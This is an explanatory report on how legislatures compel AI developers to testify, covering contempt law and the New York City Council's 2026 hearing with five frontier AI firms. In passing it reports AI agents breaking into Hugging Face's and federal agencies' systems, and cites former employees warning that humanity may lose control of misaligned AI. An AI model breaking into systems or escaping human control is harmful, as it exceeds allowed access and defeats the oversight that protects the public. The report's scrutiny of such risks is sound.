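Prosecuting a witness for contempt of Congress can punish a refusal to testify, but it cannot force the witness to testify. The House committee investigating the January 6 attack on the Capitol subpoenaed Steve Bannon in September 2021. The House voted to hold him in contempt in October, and a grand jury indicted him in November, which was fast for a federal prosecution. A jury convicted him in July 2022, but appeals kept him out of prison until July 2024, after the committee had published its report and dissolved. Bannon served four months and never testified to the committee.

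The threat of contempt has sometimes led companies and individuals to comply. In February 2023 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Meta and other technology firms for documents on their dealings with the government over the moderation of posts. In July the committee's chair, Jim Jordan, scheduled a vote to hold Mark Zuckerberg in contempt, then suspended it when Meta handed over internal documents. In early 2026 Bill and Hillary Clinton agreed to testify about Jeffrey Epstein shortly before the House was due to vote on holding them in contempt.

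**The Senate's civil route.** Since 1978 the Senate has been able to ask a federal court in Washington to order a witness to comply. If the witness disobeys the order, the judge can impose fines or detention until the witness complies. The Senate's own lawyers bring the case, without the Justice Department. The statute does not cover executive officials acting in their official capacity. That exception would probably protect Lutnick, but it would not protect the head of a company.

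The best precedent for an internet firm is Backpage, a classified advertising site that a Senate subcommittee was investigating over sex trafficking. In October 2015 the subcommittee subpoenaed its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, for documents and testimony. He did not attend the hearing in November. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to enforce the subpoena in court, and in August a judge ordered him to produce the documents. Ferrer finally appeared in January 2017 and refused to answer questions, citing his right not to incriminate himself. By then, fifteen months after the subpoena, the subcommittee had thousands of pages, which it used to report that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs of crime. An AI developer's logs might be worth a similar wait, unless the committee needed them to write a law within a few months.

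The House has no equivalent statute. It can vote to file a civil suit, but its suits have mostly been against executive officials and have taken years.

**Detention.** Each chamber can also send its own officer to arrest a witness and hold him until he cooperates. *McGrain* began when the Senate had the attorney general's brother arrested in Ohio. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* says that Congress keeps this power, "subject to practical limitations". The Senate last used it in the 1930s, against a lawyer who had let clients remove subpoenaed papers from his files, and is unlikely to use it against a company such as OpenAI. In July 2024 the House rejected, 204–210, a proposal to fine the attorney general, Merrick Garland, $10,000 a day under the same power.

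### What a company can lawfully refuse

Gibson Dunn's *The Power to Investigate* explains that judges usually will not review a congressional subpoena until someone tries to enforce it. A company that thinks a subpoena is improper therefore has to refuse to comply, and risk contempt, before a court will hear its objections.

There is an exception when a committee subpoenas a third party who has no reason to resist. *Mazars* reached the Supreme Court this way, after committees subpoenaed Donald Trump's accountants and banks. A committee that an AI developer has turned down could likewise subpoena the developer's contractor or cloud provider, and the developer might then have grounds to sue. Stanciuc reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all used the same outside contractor, Irregular, whose test environments had stayed connected to the internet.

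Once enforcement begins, a witness can object that the committee was not pursuing a subject on which Congress could legislate, though a committee investigating AI could easily show that it was. The witness can also object that the questions were not pertinent, or that the committee did not make clear why they were. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court threw out a labour organiser's contempt conviction because the committee had never properly explained what it was investigating. A chair who wanted to compel answers about the Hugging Face break-in would be wise to state the subject in writing and keep to it.

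The Fifth Amendment protects people, but not companies, from having to incriminate themselves. An engineer who feared a computer-crime charge over an AI agent's break-in could invoke it, but it would not protect the company's logs. It also does not excuse a witness from appearing. In July 2024 a Senate committee subpoenaed Ralph de la Torre, the chief executive of the bankrupt hospital chain Steward Health Care. He did not attend the September hearing, and within two weeks the Senate voted unanimously to hold him in criminal contempt, its first such vote since 1971. Arnold & Porter's *Congressional Witnesses Must Appear to Invoke the Fifth* (2026) describes a later court ruling that he should have attended and invoked the Fifth Amendment at the hearing. The court also rejected his complaint that the senators meant to "publicly humiliate and degrade" him, saying that members' motives do not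 affect the legitimacy of their inquiry.

Confidential legal advice is a stronger ground for refusing. Congress has traditionally claimed that it need not respect attorney-client privilege. But the federal appeals court in Washington reaffirmed in July 2026 that common-law privileges apply to congressional subpoenas, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States court reinforces duty to respond to congressional subpoenas* (2026). After an incident, a developer's lawyers often run the internal investigation, and the company may now feel safer withholding their report. The logs and alerts existed before any lawyer asked for them, so the privilege should not cover them.

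### Contempt law in 2025 and 2026

That July ruling came in the case of Peter Navarro, the other Trump aide the department had prosecuted. He had ignored a subpoena from the 6 January committee because he believed he was excused by executive privilege, a president's right to keep some communications confidential. Judge Millett's opinion in *United States v. Navarro* (2026) upheld his conviction. The court held that only a president or an authorised representative can invoke the privilege, and that Navarro had not shown that anyone had. Even a valid claim would not have covered everything the committee wanted, because some of it was public or personal.

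Advisers to companies read the ruling as a warning against silence. DLA Piper's *Congressional subpoenas* (2026) says a sincere belief that refusal is justified may not excuse it. It advises clients to preserve documents, object to specific requests, separate privileged material from the rest, and keep a record of their offers to the committee. It also says companies should take particular care before withholding material on anything they have discussed in podcasts, marketing or testimony. AI executives give many interviews, so they could find a blanket refusal hard to defend. A developer that followed this advice would be difficult to convict of contempt, but could still take months to hand over anything useful.

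The main legal dispute has been over the meaning of "willfully." Courts in Washington have long held that a deliberate failure to comply is enough, whatever the witness believed about his rights. In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit declined to reconsider that reading in Bannon's case, and an opinion accompanying its order said that only the Supreme Court could fix the law if it was too broad. The Supreme Court has not done so. In April 2026 it sent Bannon's case back because the Trump administration wanted to drop it, as Roll Call's *Supreme Court returns Bannon contempt of Congress case to lower court* (2026) reported.

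The trial judge, Carl Nichols, a Trump appointee, noted that his own court's judgment against Bannon still stood, according to Law & Crime, and in August he found that prosecutors had not properly explained why they wanted the case dismissed. WFTV reported that he left them free to ask again, and they did so on 5 November. In the new filing, quoted at length in Mallin's *DOJ again moves to dismiss Steve Bannon's contempt of Congress conviction*, prosecutors say that defending the conviction is "inconsistent with this Administration's enforcement priorities". They also doubt that the trial was fair, since Bannon could not argue that he had acted in good faith. Bannon's lawyers do not oppose the request, and critics told KBIA's *Both sides now?* (2026) that no one is left to argue the other side. The administration had also declined to defend Navarro's conviction, but an appeals court upheld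 it, according to Roll Call's *Appeals court upholds contempt of Congress conviction for Navarro* (2026).

So the courts have made it riskier to ignore a subpoena, while the Justice Department, which would have to prosecute, has been abandoning the best-known cases. Its stated reasons concern a former presidential adviser who claimed executive privilege, which a company's chief executive cannot claim. But prosecutors could find other reasons not to charge an AI executive, and the heads of several developers are on good terms with the president. An executive who relied on that could still be charged after a new administration takes office in January 2029, because the time limit for contempt charges, as for lying to Congress, is normally five years.

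### After 3 January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. In August, Greg Casar could only write letters. In the week of the November elections he repeated that AI chief executives should testify under oath, and Senator Ed Markey warned technology executives that the coming subpoenas would require "new forests" for the paper, according to the Korea Times' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump*. Warren is on track to chair the Banking Committee, WSOC-TV reported. Robert Garcia is expected to chair House Oversight, where Casar now sits. Garcia has told Trump's allies to "lawyer up", according to Gettys in *Trump DOJ moves to wipe out MAGA ally's contempt conviction*.

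The first subpoenas will not go out that day, because committees generally adopt new rules in the first months of each Congress, and a House chair's power to issue subpoenas alone depends on those rules. Subpoenas from the old House lapse when it ends, so a new chair who wants to pursue an unfinished demand must reissue it. The Senate regards itself as a continuing body, and the Supreme Court accepted in *McGrain* that its inquiries can outlast an election. But if Lutnick fails to appear on 17 December, Scott will have little more than two weeks left as chair to respond.

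House Oversight looks like the quickest place to compel an AI developer to testify, if it keeps its present rule, because its chair can issue a subpoena without consulting anyone. In the Senate, Warren would need Scott's agreement or a vote that her party could win without him. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that senators have been discussing a new committee to consolidate AI regulation. That committee would need its own subpoena rules, and older committees rarely give up jurisdiction quickly.

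The new majority can subpoena executives, but the "threat of prosecution" that The Korea Times described depends on prosecutors who will answer to Trump until January 2029. The Senate's civil route is therefore more dependable against a company head who is determined to resist, although it would need a vote of the full Senate and probably some Republican support. If such a fight began in February 2027 and lasted as long as the one with Backpage, the witness would appear in about May 2028. Most executives will probably negotiate long before then, as Bezos did.

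## A worked case: the New York City Council in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the New York City Council got sworn testimony from all five frontier AI developers it asked, about a month after asking. One company agreed when first asked. Three more agreed once Speaker Julie Menin had authorised subpoenas for them. The fifth, SpaceXAI, did not appear despite a subpoena and agreed to testify only after the Council threatened to take it to court.

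### From the letters to the subpoenas

Menin wrote to the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI between 15 and 17 September, Stan reported. She wanted them to take part in a 5 October hearing before a Committee of the Whole, a rare sitting of all 51 council members. The Council planned to examine the risks of AI and a set of bills to limit them. Menin argued that the city had to act for itself because the federal government had said AI companies could regulate themselves, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

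The companies had until Friday 25 September to answer. Meta agreed and promised to send a member of its senior leadership. Google and Anthropic declined, OpenAI had not agreed, and SpaceXAI had not replied. The Council published its AI bills the same day. Menin's bill would bar companies from selling or deploying an AI system in the city unless a third party had validated it and a human could shut it down.

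Menin then authorised subpoenas for the other four companies, to be served from 9 a.m. on Monday 28 September. On Sunday, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear. Anthropic confirmed late that night, a few hours before its subpoena was due to go out.

| Company | Position at the 25 September deadline | When it agreed | Witness | Testified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Agreed | By the deadline | Shane Cahill | 5 October |
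| OpenAI | Had not agreed | 27 September | Morgan Dwyer | 5 October |
| Google | Declined | 27 September | Alice Friend | 5 October |
| Anthropic | Declined | Late on 27 September | Logan Graham | 5 October |
| SpaceXAI | No reply | Announced on 13 October | Gabriela Castillo Madrid | 16 October, by video |

No chief executive attended. Menin had written to the heads of the companies, but the Council accepted whomever they chose to send. Three of the four witnesses on 5 October worked on policy, including Cahill, whose post as AI policy director for legislation only loosely fits the term "senior leadership". Only Graham's job involves testing models.

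### SpaceXAI stays away

SpaceXAI came out of a February 2026 merger that made Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, part of his rocket company SpaceX. On 28 September Menin and the Council's general counsel, Nwamaka Ejebe, issued a subpoena to Musk and the company's AI unit. It required Musk or another representative to testify, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting.

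Menin said the company had answered the subpoena with a letter saying that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend the hearing. Her office already expected the company to be absent when *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported the line-up early on 5 October.

That hearing lasted nearly ten hours, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*. Witnesses from the four companies stressed their commitment to safety, while former employees of three of the companies described a reckless culture. City officials responsible for technology, consumer protection and emergencies were also listed as witnesses. Menin said that SpaceXAI had defied the subpoena by not attending and that the Council would take the company to court, Bot Mutiny reported.

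The Council next formally notified the company that it intended to petition the New York State Supreme Court to enforce the subpoena. SpaceXAI then asked for a meeting and agreed to testify, according to ABC Color's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo de Nueva York* (2026). The Council announced the agreement on Tuesday 13 October.

It is not clear when the company agreed. TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI* reported Menin as saying that it did so two days after the Council announced that it would go to court. If she was counting from her remarks on 5 October, the company agreed on 7 October and the Council waited almost a week to announce it. It seems more likely that she was counting from the formal notice, which would then have gone out shortly before the 13th.

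On 16 October, Castillo Madrid testified under oath by video to the Council's Committee on Technology. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* gives her title as senior manager of global government affairs, while other reports call her a director or senior director. Menin called the company's testimony "not credible", according to EFE's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX*.

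A summary on the New York City Council's *Press Releases* page wrongly states that the Council issued the subpoena after SpaceXAI missed the hearing on 5 October. The Council had announced the subpoena on 28 September, and several outlets reported it that day or the next. The order matters because a company that misses a hearing it was only invited to has broken no legal duty.

### What the companies said about their reasons

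None of the companies publicly explained why it had hesitated or why it changed its mind. When Bloomberg asked about the hearing, Google declined to comment and the others did not respond, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* in The Straits Times. OpenAI wrote to the Council before the hearing, but the passage CBS quoted was about how the company tests its models. SpaceX did not respond when CNBC asked about its agreement to testify.

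The companies may have doubted that a city was the right body to question them. The federal government and the states handle most AI regulation in the United States, and even governors have limited power over a technology that crosses state lines, as Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) pointed out. Several of the companies' chiefs were also due at the White House on 29 September to sign President Trump's safety pledge. A company that preferred to deal with Washington would have had little reason to send someone to answer questions from 51 council members. This is a guess, because the companies have not explained their motives.

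### The Council's power to compel

Section 29 of the New York City Charter, the city's basic law, lets the Council investigate matters that concern the city's affairs or the Council's own powers. Council committees can require people to attend, take their testimony under oath and demand documents. The Speaker and the general counsel issued the SpaceXAI subpoena without a judge's approval.

The Council has the power to make laws, so the charter allows it to investigate a possible law. *McGrain* established the same principle for Congress. Menin and Ejebe defined the scope of their inquiry to fit that power, writing in their letter that it would assess whether risks to public safety, cybersecurity, privacy, businesses and other interests called for "immediate legislative action to protect New Yorkers".

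If a witness subpoenaed by the Council does not appear, the Council has to ask the New York State Supreme Court, the state's main trial court, for an order. Under section 2308 of the state's civil procedure law, a judge who finds that the subpoena was authorised must order the witness to comply. The judge can also send a sheriff to bring the witness in, and can jail a witness who appears but refuses, without reasonable cause, to answer a proper question.

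The money at stake is at first trivial for SpaceX, which TVN24 valued at more than $2 trillion. The judge can add costs of up to $50, and the witness owes the body that issued the subpoena a penalty of up to another $50, plus any damages. The Council had warned of penalties or other punishment under city laws and regulations, but under the state's procedure SpaceX had little to fear from missing the hearing on 5 October. Under federal law, wilfully ignoring a congressional subpoena is a crime from the start, although prosecutors seldom charge it.

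Once a judge has ordered a witness to comply, refusing is contempt of court and can lead to large fines. In April 2022 a judge of the same court fined Donald Trump $10,000 a day for failing to hand over documents that the state's attorney general had subpoenaed, and he eventually paid $110,000. The process can also be slow. In the same case, the attorney general subpoenaed Trump's testimony in December 2021, but he did not sit for questioning until August 2022, after losing an appeal, and he then mostly declined to answer.

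SpaceXAI could have argued in court that the safety of a model used worldwide is not the city's business, though New York judges generally uphold an investigative subpoena unless the information sought is plainly irrelevant to any proper inquiry. Its better argument was probably that New York's subpoenas normally reach only people and companies in the state, and both Musk and SpaceX are based in Texas. The Council could have replied that the company offers Grok to New Yorkers. If the Council had lost on this point, every other out-of-state developer would have had the same grounds for refusing to appear.

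The Council seems never to have filed a petition. CBS reported on 5 October that the city was "now pursuing legal action", but later accounts describe only a notice or a threat, and Menin spoke on 16 October of "a threat of continued legal action". When the agreement became public, CNBC did not report whether the Council was dropping its plan to go to court. SpaceXAI testified three days later, which removed the main reason for doing so. The objections it might have raised therefore remain untested in court.

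### A power the Council had hardly used

The Council had seldom issued a subpoena before this. City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?*, published shortly before the dispute with the AI companies, noted that Menin had issued none in her first eight months as Speaker, though she had promised tougher oversight. Her predecessor, Adrienne Adams, resisted calls to subpoena the police department after it missed a string of hearings in 2023. Gale Brewer, a council member and former chair of the oversight committee, could not remember a subpoena ever being seriously considered.

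The Council had good reasons to be cautious with subpoenas. Most of its oversight concerns the mayor's agencies, and subpoenaing them strains relations with the mayor. The city could also fight a subpoena and win, which would weaken every later threat to issue one. City & State therefore suggested that corporations were likelier targets, and mentioned prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, which the Council had just begun to investigate.

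The prediction about corporations was right, but the first target was an AI company, SpaceXAI. According to Tissera (2026), in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI*, this was the first subpoena Menin had issued. The Council also called it its first "on record" against a private actor, which leaves open the possibility of an earlier, unrecorded one.

A developer's lawyers who looked up the Council's past would have found little sign that it carried out threats of this kind. Menin showed that she meant this one by authorising the subpoenas and naming the hour they would be served. The companies had one weekend to decide.

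### Whether the threat caused the change

Menin says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify only because of the threat of a subpoena. The Riverdale Press' *Major AI firms will testify in front of city council, Menin says* (2026) summarises the release in which she first said so. The timing supports her. Google and Anthropic had refused by Friday but agreed by Sunday night, and a subpoena due at nine on Monday morning is an obvious reason for the change. Anthropic confirmed at almost the last possible moment, as one would expect if it wanted above all to avoid being served.

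But the companies may have had other reasons to attend. The Council published its bills on the day of the deadline, and one of them could have kept the companies' products out of the largest city in the country. That alone might have persuaded them to send someone to argue against it. News that AI agents had broken into the systems of several federal agencies was also fresh, so avoiding questions that week would have looked bad. The companies could also see who else was attending. Once Meta, OpenAI and Google were coming, SpaceXAI would have been the only other company absent if Anthropic had stayed away.

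The two exceptions, Meta and SpaceXAI, give a little more evidence about the threat's effect. Meta's case shows that not every company needed a threat. SpaceXAI did not attend the hearing on 5 October despite both the threat and the subpoena, so a threat wasn't always enough. The size of the effect can't be estimated from five companies, with no comparable group that received the letters without a threat.

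OpenAI's responses to the two requests allow a rough comparison. It sent nobody to Hawley's hearing, for which it faced no threat of a subpoena, but the following Monday it sent Dwyer to New York to discuss much the same subject. However, Hawley asked for the chief executive at five days' notice, while the Council gave more than two weeks' notice and accepted a policy official. OpenAI may have found the Council's request easier to meet.

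There is stronger evidence that the threat of court worked. SpaceXAI had resisted the letter, the publicity and the subpoena, but it agreed to appear soon after the Council gave notice of a petition. The terms of its appearance hardly explain the change. The subpoena had already let it send someone other than Musk, and video was probably available too, since two former employees of other developers had testified that way on 5 October. It did get to appear before a smaller committee instead of the full Council. It may also have decided that, after days of criticism for being the only company missing, another absence would do it more harm than appearing.

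The threat of a subpoena was probably the main reason that Google and Anthropic reversed themselves. Its effect on OpenAI is less clear, because OpenAI had not publicly refused and might have agreed anyway. The threat of court was very likely decisive for SpaceXAI. Alex Camarda of Reinvent Albany, an open-government advocacy group, had told City & State weeks earlier that threatening a subpoena can be more useful than issuing one. In this case the threat brought in three companies in two days, while the one subpoena the Council served had to be backed by a further threat.

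### Whether it was the first such testimony

The Council said that the hearing on 5 October would be the first public testimony under oath from major AI firms since the recent reports of incidents involving their models. The claim is accurate if each qualification is read literally. Three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, The Next Web found that members of Congress and state officials had responded with letters and a request for a briefing, but "No hearing. No subpoena." Hawley's hearing on 30 September was public, but no developer sent a witness. Briefings and meetings were private and unsworn. The House of Commons heard testimony eight days after the Council did.

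The claim is hard to prove completely, because a state legislature might have heard a developer's lobbyist under oath that summer without attracting notice. It would also be false without the words "since" and "public". Altman testified under oath before the Senate in May 2023, and witnesses from Anthropic and Google testified under oath before a House committee in December 2025.

CBS reported a bolder claim that day, with the city calling itself the first in the nation and the world to hold "such a hearing". That is true only if "such a hearing" means one at which developers themselves testified, since Hawley's hearing had taken place the previous Wednesday.

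## Asking questions that get usable answers

The New York hearing of 5 October 2026 is useful for studying questions because four developers faced the same ones under oath. The recording lasts 10 hours and 8 minutes, and BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) counts 830 turns by 106 speakers. BetaNYC, a civic technology group whose director also testified that day, offers a full transcript but advises users to check quotations against the video.

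Legislators can use an answer if someone can later check whether it was true or whether the company kept to it. Few of the answers that made the news that day can be checked this way, which was partly the fault of the witnesses and partly of how the questions were worded.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

The Speaker, Julie Menin, asked each witness to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered "I don't know" and added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". She said companies should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that they can keep it under human control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

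The other three gave no figure either. Logan Graham of Anthropic said his company had worked for four years on quantifying risks, including biological and cyber risks, and had published reports on how likely it thought certain threats were, as Diario Libre's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026) reported. He described the work as intricate. Shane Cahill of Meta said he did not want to be imprecise. He also said he did not have the company's risk framework to hand, according to Infobae's *Nueva York impulsa controles para la inteligencia artificial tras una audiencia* (2026).

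Google's witness, Alice Friend, gave the fullest defence. She said that Google uses set frameworks to detect dangerous capabilities, but that there is not yet a rigorous enough scientific basis for putting precise probabilities on some catastrophic risks. Her position is reasonable, because people usually estimate how often a rare disaster happens by counting past cases, and there are no past AI catastrophes to count. A figure that a policy director made up on the spot would have been worth very little. Candour also exposes companies to bad publicity. Dwyer's first three words, "I don't know", became the headline of a political newsletter (Clark, 2026).

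But Friend was defending only the refusal to give precise probabilities for catastrophes. Graham's answer shows that a company can estimate narrower threats and publish the results. Dwyer's answer also raised the question of how OpenAI decided that its current models were acceptable if a 1% chance is unacceptable and it doesn't know the chance. OpenAI could fairly reply that a safety argument can be strong without a number. A member could then ask factual questions, such as whether the company had written down such an argument for its newest model, who had approved it, and whether the council could read it.

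### Will you hold back a model that fails a test?

Menin asked the witnesses to commit, under oath, not to release a model that had failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe. She said outside evaluators and the American and British governments took part in its testing, and that the company had delayed releases to strengthen safeguards and would do so again if necessary. Diario Libre reported that none of the four witnesses made an unequivocal commitment.

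Dwyer's reply would let OpenAI consider a model safe even after an outside evaluator had failed it, though it is easy to mistake for a yes. The question made this easier by asking the company to promise two things at once, that it would obey its own tests and that it would obey an outside evaluator's. A company gives up little by promising to obey a test it writes and sets the pass mark for, but promising to obey an evaluator it did not choose gives an outsider a veto. Had Menin asked for the two promises separately, the witnesses would have found it harder to answer only the easy one and sound as if they had answered both.

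The companies also had an honest reason to hesitate. Many safety evaluations have no pass mark. They measure what a model can do, such as find flaws in software, and the developer decides what safeguards the model needs. A witness may not want to make a promise about "failing" a test that nobody has described. A question about a particular evaluator would avoid this problem: "If the UK's AI Security Institute told you before release that a model's safeguards were inadequate, would you release it anyway?"

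Dwyer's statement about past delays was probably the most useful part of her answer, because it concerned something that had already happened. OpenAI must know which releases it delayed, for how long, and what it changed in the meantime. Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down, so a member could similarly have asked what each of their companies had slowed since then.

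Some commitments are simpler, such as Councilman Frank Morano's proposal that companies get users' express consent before training models on their conversations. Anthropic said that privacy and data protection were part of its commitment to safety, which leaves unclear whether it would do as he proposed. If a company did agree, any New Yorker with an account could check whether it had kept its word.

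### Who pays for the harm?

Menin asked whether the companies would accept legal liability if a model caused serious financial loss, exposed confidential data, injured people or contributed to deaths. Dwyer said that OpenAI took its responsibility for safety very seriously. Only Google gave a fairly clear answer, according to World Journal's *4大AI巨頭代表視訊出席公聽會 拒為災難風險定概率*. Friend also told the council that "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI", Ya Libnan reported. That is a reasonable summary of a legal position, but it leaves unclear whether the developer, the business that used the model or the customer who typed the prompt would have to pay an injured person.

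No company lawyer would let a policy official accept liability in advance for four kinds of harm in unspecified cases, so the question could only produce a refusal or a statement about values. It was useful because it put the refusal on record for people drafting a bill on liability. One of the council's bills would let people harmed by foreseeable misuse of an AI system sue a company that had failed to take reasonable precautions.

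Menin then asked any company with insurance for such a catastrophe to raise a hand. The four witnesses, all on video, stayed silent. She asked whether the public would bear the cost, and people in the gallery laughed.

This was a better question, because a company either has such a policy or it doesn't. But a show of hands is a bad way to ask it, since a witness who does not move may mean "no", "I don't know" or "I'm not allowed to say", and a perjury case could not rest on any of these. The privacy group EPIC (2026) was careful to write only that none of the four could confirm having such insurance. Asking each witness by name would have forced a spoken answer. Policy staff seldom handle insurance, though, so the best approach was probably a written question asking whether the company had a policy that would pay for deaths or injuries caused by its models, what the limit was, and what the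 policy excluded.

### What happened, and can you stop it?

Before the hearing, Menin told CBS News that one of the day's questions was about a shutdown control, or kill switch: "How would a kill switch work? Would that be effective?" Because the questions use "would," a witness can answer by describing a device the company may never have built.

House Democrats had got a better answer on nearly the same subject in August, when they sent OpenAI their 23 written questions. The company replied that automated alerts page its researchers and security engineers. If these responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, they pause the activity, The Next Web (2026) reported. The members could have checked whether staff follow this rule by comparing the times of the alerts and the pauses, but OpenAI didn't send its logs with the reply.

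The council's question about OpenAI's reported firing of researchers also concerned an actual event, but Dwyer could not answer it. If the council had told OpenAI the topic beforehand, the company would have had a harder time explaining why its witness had not learned the answer.

### What do you think of our bill?

New York City's Public Advocate, Jumaane Williams, is an elected watchdog who can introduce bills in the city council but cannot vote on them. In his press release, he reports asking the witnesses which guardrail they would "push back the hardest" against, and why (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). The release adds that the question implies lawmakers should aim for exactly that guardrail. A company that understood this would have had an incentive to name a guardrail that would do it no harm, or to name none. The release does not include any answers.

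Questions about policy did produce one notable concession from Dwyer, who said that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were not enough to make AI safe, and that OpenAI supported regulation of frontier models. Less than a week earlier, AI executives had signed a voluntary pledge at the White House. Graham welcomed "smart regulation" and saw a role for state and local governments, while Friend wanted a comprehensive federal framework. From these answers, a council member could learn that Anthropic was more open to local rules than Google. Reporters can compare these positions with what the companies' lobbyists later do.

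Asking about the text of a bill would have been more informative. Menin's own bill, for example, deals with outside validation and human shutdown. According to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*, the validation would cover performance, privacy, safety and disparate impact (unequal effects on different groups), and each violation could cost up to $25,000. A member could read out the shutdown clause and ask whether every model the company now sells in New York would comply. The answer would show how much the bill would change, and the company could not easily retract it later to argue that compliance was impossible.

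The table lists the most checkable answer of each kind. All but one come from the hearing.

| Kind of question | Most checkable answer | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Anthropic publishes estimates of how likely certain threats are | The published reports |
| A commitment | OpenAI has delayed releases to strengthen safeguards | Dated release plans and test results |
| Liability | None; all four stayed silent on catastrophe insurance | The insurance policy, if there is one |
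| A fact | OpenAI pauses activity when staff cannot clear an alert within 30 minutes (written reply, August) | Logs of alerts and pauses |
| An opinion | OpenAI supports regulation of frontier models | Its lobbying on particular bills |

The companies' most checkable answers describe their past or current actions, even when Menin had asked for a forecast or a promise.

### What the former employees added

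Former employees opened the hearing. Coxon told the council that AI companies had a startup mindset of moving fast, breaking things and fixing them later, which suited a photo-sharing app but not "the most powerful technology ever built". He acknowledged that AI could bring great benefits, but said that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI systems, which could end in human extinction. He warned that AI was close to being able to do the research that improves it, and he wanted companies to stop advancing frontier models until they could meet verifiable safety conditions.

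Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, wanted more transparency and slower development of the leading models. He also argued that the companies should not hold so much power, because that could lead to authoritarian or oligarchic rule. When Menin asked how to balance safety against the race with China, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said there was a reasonably high chance that American companies were building an adversary at home, in the form of misaligned AI, and that it might one day be more powerful than China.

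Most of this was opinion or forecast. Coxon's "more likely than not" is no easier to check than Dwyer's "I don't know", though Coxon did at least say which outcome he thought likelier. Former employees are more useful when they describe specific practices they saw, such as who could postpone a test or what happened after an engineer raised an alarm. EPIC noted that former employees had also described insufficient care in testing for risks before release. A member could ask for an example and then ask the company about it that afternoon.

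The order of the panels helped with this. When former employees speak first, members can ask the companies about that testimony, and the companies can correct it under oath. Companies that speak first may never have to respond to it. But going second also lets company witnesses listen and prepare, and a former employee can't reply to them unless the chair recalls him. Chen reported that Menin had also invited current and former employees to come forward confidentially, which could let members ask about a fact without exposing the person who supplied it.

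### Why members ask questions that get no information

In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), the political scientist Ju Yeon Park measured grandstanding in transcripts of 12,820 House committee hearings from 1997 to 2016. She defined grandstanding as using a hearing to send a political message, for example by framing an issue or attacking a party, rather than to gather information. People recruited online judged a sample of members' statements, and Park used their judgments to train a statistical model that scored every statement for grandstanding.

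Members with less power over legislation grandstanded more. Scores were higher among minority members when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, among members of powerful committees who did not chair them, and in committees on subjects where the president has most of the power, such as foreign affairs. In a later study, *Electoral Rewards for Political Grandstanding* (2023), Park found that members who grandstanded more later won a larger share of the vote. So members who use their five minutes for a speech may be acting rationally.

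House Democrats fitted the first pattern in 2026, as the minority under a unified Republican government. From January 2027 they will be able to pass bills through the House, so Park's findings suggest they will have somewhat less reason to grandstand. Her data don't include city councils, so they are weak evidence about New York's. One of the more rhetorical questions there came from Williams, who has no vote on the council, which is at least suggestive. But Menin, who has more power over the council's bills than anyone, also asked questions that suited the cameras.

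Questioners also depend on whom the committee has invited. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), by Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You, covers 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. The amount of analytical information in testimony varied with the kind of organisation the witness came from. Partisan considerations also affected how much committees sought information from outsiders and which outsiders they chose.

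This supports mixing company and outside witnesses, as the council did. It is weaker evidence of what a company witness will reveal, because testimony can be full of analysis and still avoid the one fact a member needs. Timing matters too. EPIC's lawyer, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, spoke about nine hours into the video, hours after Menin had questioned the companies, so members could not use her testimony in those exchanges.

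### Habits that help

Members can get more specific answers if staff send witnesses the relevant documents before the hearing. Cahill could not discuss Meta's risk framework in detail because he didn't have it with him. Meta, like the other three companies, has published its framework, so council staff could have sent him the relevant page and asked about a particular line. Companies' own letters are a poor substitute. Before the hearing, OpenAI wrote that it tested models for dangerous capabilities and monitored for failures of its safeguards, which gives members no figure or date to ask about.

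Documents can also reveal a contradiction to ask about. At a House hearing in 2019, Representative Katie Porter asked Mark Begor, the chief executive of the credit bureau Equifax, whether he would read out his Social Security number, birth date and address, and he declined. She had read the company's court filings, so she could then ask why its lawyers were arguing that exposing the same information about millions of people had caused no harm.

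**One questioner should have time to follow up.** Menin could press the panel because she was presiding and did not have to stop after five minutes. Her exchange with Dwyer shows why a second question matters, even though the second answer was little better than the first. Turns across the whole hearing averaged about 44 seconds, enough for a short question and a short answer but not for reading out a long list of harms.

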